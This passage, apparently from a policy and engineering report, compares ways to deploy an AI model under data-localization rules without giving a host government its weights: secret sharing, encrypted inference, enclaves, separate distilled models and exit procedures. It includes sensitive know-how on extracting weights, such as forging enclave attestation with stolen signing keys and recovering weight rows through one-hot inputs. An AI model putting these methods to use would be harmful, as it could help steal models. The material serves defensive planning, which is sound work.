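The design depends on the threshold, which is the number of hosts needed to recover the weights. The table assumes that one host is in Switzerland and the others are in X. *PUMA*'s method is unsuitable for this arrangement because any two of its three hosts can recover the weights, so the two in X could do so without the Swiss host.

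| Arrangement | Threshold | Shares X can reach | Shares Switzerland can reach | Can X recover the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hosts in X | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Two hosts in X | 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| One host in X | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| One host in X, whose staff can also log into the Swiss host | 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

A second local host protects against thieves but not against X, which can demand the shares of both. The simplest version therefore has one host on each side of the border. In either safe arrangement, X is one share short of the threshold, so one successful demand to a host abroad is enough for it to obtain the model. With all three hosts abroad and a threshold of two, X is two shares short.

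A government that controls the local hosts can also make them cheat by sending false values, hoping that the Swiss host's replies will reveal something about that host's share. A system that tolerates one cheating host out of three doesn't help if X controls two, so the developer needs a protocol that stays secure when every local host cheats at once. Such protocols exist, but they are slower. *SMASH*, a paper on running large language models split among hosts, reports that in existing cheating-resistant systems the traffic for steps such as softmax grows with the square of the number of hosts. Going from two hosts to four would roughly quadruple that traffic.

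Under a processing rule, the second design has the same problem as the first. The Swiss host takes part in every multiplication, so some of the processing happens in Switzerland. The design complies only if the regulator accepts that masked shares aren't data about the patient and judges each server separately. A facility rule that covers every host also prohibits the design.

### Traffic for each generated word

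A developer estimating the cost of the second design needs a paper in which no host sees the weights, but many papers on private inference study other setups. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, although their method also works with linear layers whose weights are split. *SecMoE* (2026) uses a common arrangement in which the server holds the whole model and the client holds only its own request.

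The difference affects the cost. If two hosts each hold part of a weight and part of a request, they have to compute

(*w*₀ + *w*₁) × (*x*₀ + *x*₁) = *w*₀*x*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₀*x*₁ + *w*₁*x*₀.

Each host can compute one of the first two products alone, but the last two require the hosts to cooperate. If one host held the whole weight, only one product would require cooperation, so speeds measured in that arrangement overstate how fast a model with split weights runs.

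*MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) hides both the request and the weights. It reduces traffic by having the model skip earlier parts of a text that barely affect the next token (a word or piece of a word). Of the eight settings compared, the most accurate used about 140 megabytes. This is probably per token, because the paper's main efficiency tests measure traffic that way.

At that rate, a 300-token answer requires 42 gigabytes of traffic. If the cloud company charges a hypothetical 5 cents per gigabyte, the traffic alone costs $2.10. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, each token takes at least 1.1 seconds and the whole answer takes more than five and a half minutes.

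A real deployment would need more. Zeng and colleagues ran their main efficiency tests with *PUMA*'s three-host method, which has the wrong threshold for this design, and they note that multiplication takes more traffic between two hosts than among three. The 7-billion-weight model they were imitating was too big for their equipment, so they shrank its internal lists of numbers from 4,096 entries to 1,024. Without their shortcut, the three-host system used between three and eight times as much traffic. Their test network also had a delay of only 0.3 milliseconds, far less than a link between countries would have.

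The network traffic these designs need is falling. *EncFormer* (2026) combines secret sharing with encrypted computation and reports 1.4 to 30 times less traffic than earlier systems of that kind. Before using such a figure, a developer should check whether either party in the test held the weights in readable form.

### Keeping a small part of the model abroad

A cheaper variant of the second design divides the model unequally. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes a way to run models on cheap machines that an attacker might control. The method splits some of the model's tables of weights and keeps the small, most informative part on a trusted machine. The untrusted machine holds the rest and does most of the computation. The trusted machine adds random numbers to its results so that the untrusted machine can't use them to work out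 the missing part.

If the developer put the trusted machine in Switzerland and the other machine in X, the Swiss machine could be small. But both machines see the request, so users lose their privacy. The part of the model in X also consists of real weights with important pieces missing, rather than random-looking numbers, so a government could try to repair it by further training. Refael and colleagues found that such repairs had limited success, and even less when more of the model was kept on the trusted machine. Their experiments cover only the repairs they tried, and a government with more computing power and a good open model to start from might do better, whereas no amount of computing power would help it recover a missing random share.

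### Encrypted requests to a model abroad

The third design uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The weights stay on a foreign server, and the key that decrypts the request stays in X.

In a toy version, the user's device picks a secret number, 30, and works modulo 101. It hides the request, 2, by multiplying it by 30, and sends 60. The foreign server multiplies 60 by the weight, 42, to get 2,520, which is 96 modulo 101, and returns 96. The device then looks for the number that gives 96 when multiplied by 30, and finds 84, the correct product of 2 and 42. The server never receives the 2 or the 84. This version is far too weak to use, because anyone running the server who correctly guesses one request can work out the 30 and read all the others.

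Real schemes hide each number behind random noise. For a language model, the process works as follows, as He, Wang and colleagues describe in *ENSI* (2025):

1. The user's device turns the text into numbers, encrypts them and keeps the decryption key.
2. It sends the encrypted numbers to the foreign server, along with special keys that allow computation but not decryption.
3. The server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, using weights that it holds in readable form.
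4. It returns an encrypted result, which only the device can decrypt.

The noise grows with each multiplication, so the server has to regularly refresh the encrypted numbers in a slow step called bootstrapping. It also has to replace functions such as softmax with approximations built from addition and multiplication.

All this makes the third design very slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 366 seconds to run a model with 8 billion weights on a 128-token input using one Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same equipment. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) generate each new token in less than 100 seconds with the same model, partly by reusing work from earlier tokens. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token answer takes more than eight hours. That speed might suit a hospital that analyses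 a few records overnight and needs only a short answer about each, but not a chatbot. Homomorphic encryption makes little use of the network, so Liu and colleagues consider it a possible choice where communication is very expensive, even though it takes at least a thousand times as much computation as secret sharing.

X's government can't get any weights from the user's device except in Fan and colleagues' system, where the device holds the embedding table, which has about 525 million entries, or 6.5 percent of the weights. A developer that wants to keep the table abroad too has to look up the embeddings under encryption, which takes more computation.

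The government of the country where the server sits can get the whole model, because the server holds it in readable form. The design protects the model from X but relies on a single foreign host, so it makes most sense when the server is somewhere the developer already keeps a complete copy, such as its headquarters. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes another option, in which the server holds encrypted weights. If the same key protects the weights and the requests, the encrypted model and its key work like two shares. The foreign government can reach the encrypted model and X can reach the key, so neither can read the weights alone.

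A demand for the user's key is less dangerous in this design than in others. If the server's weights aren't encrypted, the key decrypts only requests and answers, so a facility rule that keeps encryption keys in X does the developer no harm. The design also satisfies a storage rule if encrypted requests may leave the country. It fails a processing rule because the computation happens abroad, even though the server can't decrypt the data.

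The developer also can't read users' requests or the model's answers, so a filter against misuse has to run under encryption, which is slow, or on the user's device, where the user may be able to remove it. A user can also try to imitate the model by collecting many of its answers. Encrypting the requests doesn't prevent this, and it makes suspicious patterns harder to notice.

### Encrypted weights in local enclaves

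Only the fourth design does all the computing in X. It relies on enclaves, hardware-protected areas of a processor that run code on data the machine's operator isn't meant to see. Recent enclaves can include the graphics chips that run large models.

The developer uses an enclave like this:

1. It encrypts the weights and sends the file to a data centre in X. The key stays on a server in Switzerland.
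2. A machine in X starts an enclave. The processor measures the code inside and signs a report with a secret key built into the chip.
3. The Swiss server checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, it sends the weights' key in a form that only that enclave can open.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers requests.

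Before step 4, X's government can reach the encrypted file but not the key. Step 4 puts the whole model and its key in X. The government then doesn't need help from a foreign host, because it only has to defeat the processor that protects the model, which it can seize, open and study for as long as it likes.

Liu and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken into hardware enclaves, especially through side channels, which are clues such as how long an operation takes. They doubt that anyone can remove every side channel from a modern processor.

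Attackers with physical access to the machine have even better methods. Since 2025, several academic teams have demonstrated attacks on current server processors by placing a small device between the processor and its memory. The parts cost between tens of dollars and about a thousand dollars. Some of these attacks extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign their reports. Chip makers responded that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

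A stolen signing key does more damage than access to one enclave. With it, an attacker can forge a report for a program that isn't running in an enclave. The Swiss server accepts the signature and sends the key for the weights to that program, which saves the weights to disk. The attacker might have taken the signing key from a different machine of the same type. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from chips it has registered, but those chips are also in X.

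Enclaves also depend on the hardware manufacturer as the root of trust, as He and colleagues note. A government that can order the manufacturer to approve a false report may be able to get the key without visiting the data centre. Most enclaves for large models use American chips, so the fourth design adds the United States to the governments to count.

The Swiss server offers less control than the indispensable share in the second design. It can withhold the key the next time a machine restarts, and the approved software can erase the weights after a day unless the server renews its permission. But an attacker who has broken the enclave needs the key only once. If the developer runs 50 machines and each restarts once a month, the server handles 600 key requests a year, and wrongly approving one can give an attacker a permanent copy of the model.

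In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use an enclave to handle the user's text, while ordinary graphics chips outside it hold the weights and multiply them by masked numbers. A developer could adapt this by putting the enclave in X and the graphics chips abroad, but data would then have to cross the border at every layer, and the computation abroad would violate a rule that requires processing in X.

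This arrangement keeps the weights out of the enclave, but their secrecy still depends on it. If an attacker controls the enclave and sends the chips a list made up of a 1 followed by zeros, the chips return the first row of a table of weights. Moving the 1 along the list reveals the other rows, so a table with 4,096 rows takes 4,096 requests. Huang and colleagues prevent this by checking and restricting the enclave's software. They don't consider physical attacks or side channels. That exclusion is common in this research, but a government that had the machine would try those attacks first.

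The fourth design satisfies a storage rule, a processing rule, and a facility rule about who owns and runs the data centre, since a local company can do both. A rule that every key must be held locally defeats it, because X would then hold the encrypted file and its key without having to attack the processor. Apple's experience in China shows that such a demand can come after the service has started.

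### Signs that a design has drifted

A sound design can become unsafe without anyone deciding to change it. Engineers fix an outage, a manager cuts costs or a regulator adds a condition, and a government gains a share. A developer should count the shares again whenever it notices one of these changes:

- Someone stores a backup of the foreign share in X. In the two-host version of the second design, this raises X's reach from one share to two. Encrypting the backup helps only if X can't reach the key.
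- The service switches to local servers when the foreign host fails. Those servers need enough shares to run the model, so X can reach the weights even if the switch happens for only an hour a year.
- The foreign host hires an administrator who lives in X, or gives the local host's staff a login for emergencies.
- One company takes over the running of several hosts. For the share count, they are now a single host.
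- A regulator asks for custody of a key. The developer should find out what that key opens, because the key to a user's request is harmless to the weights and the key to an encrypted model is not.
- The Swiss server's list of approved software or chips grows. An old version added to keep a customer's machines running may have a known flaw.
- An update makes the system faster by changing how it splits the weights.

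The last change, packing several secret numbers into each share, is easy to miss because the number of hosts stays the same. Zhang and colleagues, who study image models, do this to reduce traffic. If a curve of degree *d* hides *k* numbers, the secrets are safe from at most *d* − *k* + 1 hosts acting together. With five hosts and a curve of degree 2, ordinary sharing withstands two colluding hosts, but packing two weights into each share reduces that to one. Even if no server had moved, a country with two of the hosts could then learn something about the weights.

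The developer can test for some of these changes by disconnecting the foreign hosts for a few minutes. In the first three designs, the service should stop. If users in X keep getting new answers, a working copy of the model, or enough shares to run one, is somewhere the developer didn't expect. The test doesn't reveal idle backups or forgotten logins, so the developer also has to inspect storage and access lists. The test is less useful for the fourth design, where enclaves that already have the key can keep working until their permission runs out.

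### How the designs fit the rules

The table applies where the storage rule allows requests to go abroad once a local server has stored a copy. If a country also bans transfers, the first three designs are legal only if masked or encrypted requests don't count as data.

| Design | Storage rule | Processing rule | Facility rule | What X holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local records, all hosts abroad | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied only if the rule covers just the database | No shares |
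| All hosts local except one | Satisfied | Not satisfied, unless the regulator exempts the foreign host | Satisfied only if the rule exempts the foreign host | Every share but one |
| Encrypted requests, model abroad | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied if the rule covers only the database and the keys to requests | No weights, if embedding also happens abroad |
| Encrypted weights in local enclaves | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied unless the rule requires local custody of every key | The whole model, protected by hardware |

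## What can be done when every share must be local

Enclaves satisfy a strict processing rule, but they put the whole model inside machines that the local government can seize. A developer that won't take this risk can send the country a model it is willing to lose, use a local company's model, or stay out of the market. It can also ask officials for an exception or seek protection under a treaty. Sometimes the developer's own government has already forbidden it to move the model abroad, as the United States did with two models in June 2026.

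### A separate model for one market

If the developer trains a second model for country X and puts all its shares there, X's government can reach all of that model but no part of the main one. The developer should plan as if the government already had a copy of the second model, even if that model is split among several local hosts.

Suppose the main model is worth $10 billion to the developer, the second one is worth $200 million, and X has a 10 percent chance per year of taking whatever runs there. The chance over five years is about 41 percent, so the expected loss is $4.1 billion if the developer sends the main model and $82 million if it sends the second. Sales in X of $40 million a year would total $200 million over that period, which would cover the smaller loss and a $50 million training bill but would be far less than the larger loss.

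The developer has to test and update two models, and customers in X will notice that people elsewhere get better answers. Sales staff will then want to bring in the main model for one important client, which would undo the arrangement.

### Apple's model for China

Apple has come close to this approach in China. Its AI features, Apple Intelligence, reached American iPhones about two years ago but not Chinese ones, because public AI services in China need registration. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said Apple would use his company's AI in phones sold in China. In August 2026, AsiaOne's *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026) reported that Apple had also trained its own large language model specifically for China. The report relied on three unnamed people, and neither company commented.

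By then Apple had its registration, which the internet regulator announced on 15 July 2026 along with those of six other AI services that run on phones, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026). AsiaOne describes Apple as the first foreign company to get Beijing's approval for a proprietary model. TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) reports that on 29 September Apple received further permits that allowed recent iPhones to support the features and Alibaba's models. Developers began testing on 4 November. On 1 December Apple sent them a third test version, with the public release still due that month, according to Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

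Apple's AI features for China run on the company's own models (Constantin, 2026, *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen*). Users can also use Alibaba's Qwen model in Siri and two other tools, for example to ask about a photo. The release doesn't include Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant Apple showed in June.

MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) adds that requests needing a server go to machines in China instead of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests privately. It also reports that phones sold in mainland China download a local content filter and keep the Chinese version of the features when their owners travel. The site gives no source for these details, so they are less certain than the dates. If they are right, Apple has largely separated the Chinese service from its main one.

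Apple hasn't said that protecting its weights was a reason for training a separate model. The reported motives are regulatory approval and control over the product. Apple also had less secrecy to lose than most developers, because anyone who buys a phone physically possesses the models that run on it. It's unclear what Alibaba's support involved. If Apple trained the model on Alibaba's servers, China could have accessed the weights before any customer had them.

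The case is better evidence that a foreign company can get its own model approved in China. Even so, Apple's process took 17 months from Tsai's announcement to the registration, with one of China's largest technology companies as a partner. A small developer would probably find approval harder to get.

### How much of the main model a distilled one carries

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", is often the cheapest way to make a good model for X. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the modern method in 2015.

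Suppose a medical note begins "The patient has a". The teacher gives the next word a 70 percent chance of being "fever", 20 percent "cough" and 10 percent "rash". An untrained student might give 40, 30 and 30 percent. A common measure of the gap between them is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* is the student's. Here it comes to 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.20. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring this figure towards zero over millions of examples. The student learns more from the three percentages than it would from the word "fever" alone, since they also tell it that a cough is twice as likely as a rash.

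The student contains none of the teacher's weights, and a thief who steals the student can't work back to them, but the thief does get much of the teacher's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model, with 671 billion weights, solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion weights, trained on text that R1 had written, solved 72.6 percent. Another model with 32 billion weights, which DeepSeek trained by trial and error without R1's examples, solved 47 percent.

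Those models are old, and one competition is a narrow test. Still, a model with a twentieth of the weights got about nine-tenths of the score. If a developer splits its model to keep an ability such as finding flaws in software away from X, a student model that has learned this ability gives it to X anyway.

The developer can limit the damage by choosing what to train the student model on. A student trained only on bank forms and medical letters will learn less about hacking than one trained on every kind of request. The developer should still test for the abilities it meant to leave out, because abilities overlap. Further training by the new owner may restore some of the omitted abilities.

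| How the developer makes the model for X | What X gets by taking it |
|---|---|
| Adds a small set of weights to the main model | The main model |
| Stores the main model's weights less precisely | Nearly all of the main model |
| Distils the main model on every kind of request | None of the main weights, but much of the ability |
| Distils the main model on a few tasks | Ability at those tasks and perhaps related ones |
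| Trains a new model on separate data | Only what the new model can do, plus its design |

Whoever takes the weights also needs the program that combines them. If both models use the same program, X also learns how the main model is designed.

### Using a local company's model

A developer can avoid sending any weights by selling its product with someone else's model inside. Apple partly does this with Qwen. Mercedes-Benz has put Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, in its updated E-Class, according to the list of popular stories in TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026).

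This suits a company that mainly sells phones or cars, but it leaves a company whose main product is the model with little to sell. That company might still earn money from software built around the local model, though the partner would receive the users' requests, control the quality of the answers and be able to raise the price it charges.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the local model can't answer a question. If the software passes the question to the developer's own model, either the question leaves the country, which breaches the processing rule, or the main weights have to be kept in the country. The software can avoid both problems by returning an error.

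A company's home government can also interfere. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that White House and congressional officials were examining Apple's deal with Alibaba, partly because they worried it would help a Chinese company improve its AI.

### Staying out of the market

Neither ChatGPT nor Anthropic's Claude is available in China. A developer that stays out of a country keeps every share abroad and puts no local staff at risk, but it gives up the revenue and leaves the market to rivals.

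Secret sharing doesn't stop people in the country from distilling the model, which means training their own models on its answers, because the hosts are answering requests as they should. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had done this to Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges. The developer has to look for suspicious accounts instead, so it must be able to see at least who is sending requests and how often.

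### Exemptions and trade agreements

Some of the rules described earlier allow exceptions, such as the permits that Indonesian banks can get for foreign data centres. A developer should ask for the smallest exception that keeps the model safe. In the design with one indispensable share abroad, that means permission for a single foreign host. The regulator would keep the database, the other hosts and the power to cut the connection, so it would give up much less than if the whole service ran abroad. The developer should also agree on what happens when the permission runs out. If the contract obliges it to keep the service going, it will have to move the last share into the country, and a two-year exemption will only have postponed the loss of the model. Some exemptions don't help, such as Russia's until 2032, which still requires processing in Russia.

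Trade agreements offer broader relief, at least in principle. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since July 2020, bars its members from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in their territory as a condition of doing business there. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Australia, Vietnam and Britain, has a similar clause. Both clauses would cover a server that holds a weight share, because they apply to a machine regardless of what it stores.

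The exceptions cover many of the cases in which a developer would need help:

- Both agreements leave out government procurement and information that a government holds or has someone process for it. Australia's rule on national health records probably falls under this exception.
- The CPTPP lets a member require local facilities for a legitimate public policy objective, as long as the rule isn't arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism and goes no further than necessary.
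- The CPTPP's clause doesn't protect banks and other financial institutions. The USMCA has a separate clause for them, which applies only if regulators have immediate, direct, complete and ongoing access to the data.
- Both agreements let a member do what it considers necessary for its essential security.

Only governments can bring a case under these clauses, so a developer has to persuade one to take up its complaint. The United States isn't in the CPTPP, and in October 2023 it withdrew its support for similar clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization. Vietnam got other CPTPP members to promise not to challenge its cybersecurity law for five years, a period that ended in January 2024. Russia, China, India, Indonesia, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan belong to neither agreement.

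The two agreements restrict demands for source code, and the USMCA extends this to an "algorithm", which it defines as a sequence of steps for solving a problem. Neither agreement mentions model weights, and a list of learned numbers isn't obviously source code or an algorithm. A developer could argue that the weights are part of the software, but a trade panel would then have to settle a question that the negotiators never considered.

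### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that the host country places partly under foreign legal protection. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of its most important state registers in a data centre in Luxembourg, and that Luxembourg's officials wouldn't enter Estonia's premises there without permission. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

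These two agreements protect only a state's own data and systems, not a private developer's weights. A 2018 Bahraini law applies the law of a foreign cloud customer's home country to data the customer stores in Bahrain, and its wording is broad enough to include weights. Saudi Arabia published a draft "Global AI Hub Law" in April 2025 that would let foreign states and their companies run data centres in the kingdom under foreign law. Officials wrote the draft with AI in mind, so it comes closest to covering a model, but a developer could not rely on it until the law was adopted and the two governments had signed an agreement.

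Suppose X gave such protection to three local hosts and let American law govern all of them. On paper, X could reach none of the shares, but the United States could reach all three. To avoid this, the developer would need a different protecting state for each host, such as the United States, Japan and Switzerland. The servers would all be in X, as the processing rule requires, but each state could legally reach only as many shares as if the servers were abroad.

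Three shares would still be physically in the country. In April 2024 Ecuador's police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice president who had taken refuge there. Mexico cut off diplomatic relations, but Ecuador kept him in custody. A similar raid on a data centre could be quick, since an 800-gigabyte share takes less than 15 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second.

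Encrypting the disks and keeping the keys in memory would make a raid harder, but X has little reason to agree to any of this if it passed the rule to let its officials inspect the servers. Data embassies are more promising for a country that wants foreign customers. Such a country could hold one share of a model that serves other places, and its promise to stay out of the data embassy would lower the yearly risk to that share.

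### When the developer's own government forbids the move

Export controls can prevent a developer from sending weights to local hosts, even if it accepts the risk of using them. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to the list of technologies that need an export licence. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule also covered advanced models that foreign companies trained on American-controlled hardware, unless they made the weights public.

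The rule exempted many transfers to companies from 18 close allies, including Japan but not Switzerland. The deployment used in these examples might therefore have needed a licence for its Swiss host.

That depends on whether one random-looking share counts as weights. American export rules don't treat sending a file as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end and meets certain other conditions, such as keeping the means of decryption from third parties. A developer could argue that a share is as unreadable as an encrypted file. But with a threshold of two, any second share works as the key, so the Japanese and Swiss hosts hold enough to recover the model without the American one. If the threshold were three, the shares abroad would not be enough, and the argument would be much stronger.

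Nobody had to settle the point, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the Trump administration promised a replacement but didn't say what form it would take. The former official Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the old controls on models were unenforced, so a developer should have a lawyer check what remains on the control list.

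On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed the next restriction without a public rule, in a letter to Anthropic about its Fable and Mythos models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a country, including to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone late that evening, Fortune (2026) reported.

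About two weeks later, the department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare calls the episode the first time the United States enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

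The letter covered people who only used the models as well as the movement of weights, so a developer could have kept every share in California and still broken the order by having a model answer a question from Tokyo. Harvard Law Review points out that the law leaves open whether a reply to a foreign user is an export, but a developer under such an order can't wait for a court to decide.

The table assumes that the developer is American and has no licence, and that its customers are in X, which has a processing rule.

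| Plan | X's processing rule | American control on exporting weights | American ban on foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hosts in the United States | Broken | Obeyed | Broken |
| Hosts in the United States, Japan and Switzerland | Broken | Unclear for shares | Broken |
| All hosts in X | Obeyed | Broken | Broken |
| A separate, weaker model in X | Obeyed | Obeyed if the control doesn't cover that model | Obeyed if the ban doesn't cover that model |
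| A local company's model | Obeyed | Not affected | Not affected |

Letters of this kind name a company and its products, and the government doesn't normally publish them. Just Security notes that in the chip trade they have often come before broader public restrictions. A developer therefore can't rule out a ban by reading the regulations, and it shouldn't promise a foreign customer that a particular model will always be available. Under the order, a host in Ohio may also need a licence to let a Swiss administrator work on the server.

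On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened a different kind of restriction, "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres abroad. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that he gave no details and hadn't yet told his officials. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said his administration wouldn't let a planned data centre in Finland go ahead.

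The tax is only a threat so far, and Trump contradicted himself about whether companies could still build abroad if they paid it. If it became law, it would raise the cost of a new data centre in X, and also of one in Japan or Switzerland that kept a share safe. Renting servers from independent foreign companies might avoid the tax, since the developer wouldn't be building anything, and the share count is already a reason to use such companies.

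### TikTok's algorithm

For more than five years, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, faced incompatible demands from two governments over TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the video each user sees next. The algorithm is the most valuable part of the product and, like a language model, depends on numbers learned from data.

In August 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Two weeks later China added personalised recommendation technology to the list of technologies that need an export licence. ByteDance then needed Beijing's approval to include the algorithm in a sale.

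ByteDance first tried a localization plan, moving American users' data to servers run by the American company Oracle and offering to let Oracle inspect the code. This didn't satisfy Congress, which passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell and barred the sold business from cooperating with ByteDance on running the recommendation algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, but Trump, back in office, repeatedly delayed its enforcement.

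The two sides closed a deal in January 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each took 15 percent of a new American company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. The new company is to retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's American cloud. A Chinese official had said in September 2025 that the agreement would include a licence to use the algorithm.

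The result resembles a separate model for one market, because the American version will drift from the one ByteDance runs elsewhere. The public terms don't show whether the new company started from ByteDance's trained weights or only from its code. If it received the weights, ByteDance gave up the secrecy of a version it was still using in other countries.

American lawmakers wanted to take control of TikTok's algorithm away from ByteDance because they feared foreign control of what Americans see. A government that only wants AI requests processed at home might accept less than a transfer of control. But China's change to its export list shows how quickly a developer's home government can block a transfer once it knows that another government wants the technology. A developer should get any export licence it needs before signing a contract for local hosting, and the contract should let it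 withdraw if the licence is cancelled.

### Leaving a market

Suppose a developer has one host each in X, Japan and Switzerland, with a threshold of two. X orders the developer to bring in a second share, and the developer decides to leave the country instead. X may already have copied the share on its territory. The other hosts can make that copy useless by changing their own shares without changing the weights. Amir Herzberg and colleagues developed this technique, called proactive secret sharing, in 1995.

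The first example of a threshold scheme hid a weight of 42 in a line, using arithmetic that wraps around at 101. To renew the shares, the remaining hosts add a second line with height 0 at position 0 and a random slope, say 13. This keeps the weight at 42 but changes the height at every other position.

| | X (position 1) | Japan (position 2) | Switzerland (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 72 | 1 | 31 |
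| Height of the added line | Not sent | 26 | 39 |
| New share | None | 27 | 70 |

Japan and Switzerland can still recover 42 from their new shares, 27 and 70. If X combines its old share, 72, with Japan's new 27, it gets 16, which is wrong. Because the slope was random, X learns nothing about the secret from this result.

The host in X must take no part in the renewal, because if it learned that the slope was 13, it could add 13 to its old share and get 85, which works with the new shares. The developer also needs a new host in another country to bring the number of hosts back to three.

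Renewal doesn't change the old shares that still exist. X's 72 and Japan's old 1 give 42 today, and they will give 42 in ten years. If X has kept *k* old shares and *s* other old shares survive somewhere, the weights are safe for certain only if

*k* + *s* ≤ *t* − 1,

where *t* is the threshold. In this example *k* is 1 and *t* is 2, so *s* must be 0, and both Japan and Switzerland have to erase every old copy. With five hosts and a threshold of three, one old share could survive abroad without enabling X to recover the weights.

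Erasing every copy is hard because the old share also remains in places like last month's backup in Tokyo or a broken disk sent back to the manufacturer. Instead of searching for every copy, a host can store its share only in encrypted form, use a new key after each renewal, and destroy the old key. The developer can inspect the host's procedures but cannot prove that nobody kept the key.

Renewing the shares on a schedule, such as once a month, also protects a service that isn't leaving. An attacker then has to collect enough shares between two renewals, instead of taking one this year and another the next. Renewal doesn't protect against a government that can reach every host at once.

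The order of the steps matters when a developer leaves. Officials who learn of the plan early may seize the servers or threaten employees, so much of the work should come before the announcement:

1. Get staff and their families out of X if they might face threats.
2. Remove every login from X to the foreign hosts.
3. Disconnect the host in X and renew the remaining shares without it.
4. Erase the old shares abroad, along with their backups or the keys to them.
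5. Tell customers, and return or delete their data as the law and their contracts require.
6. Erase the share in X, on the assumption that someone has copied it.

Customers get little warning this way. A hospital that relies on the model needs time to find another, so the developer should warn customers when they sign up that it may stop the service at short notice. It could also keep a weaker model running in X during the change.

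None of these steps helps if X ever held enough shares to meet the threshold, or could read the weights from an enclave. New shares of the same weights protect only the copies that are still split. X can keep running its copy after the developer closes its office there, and retraining the main model won't change that copy. The developer can only keep later models out of X and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete.
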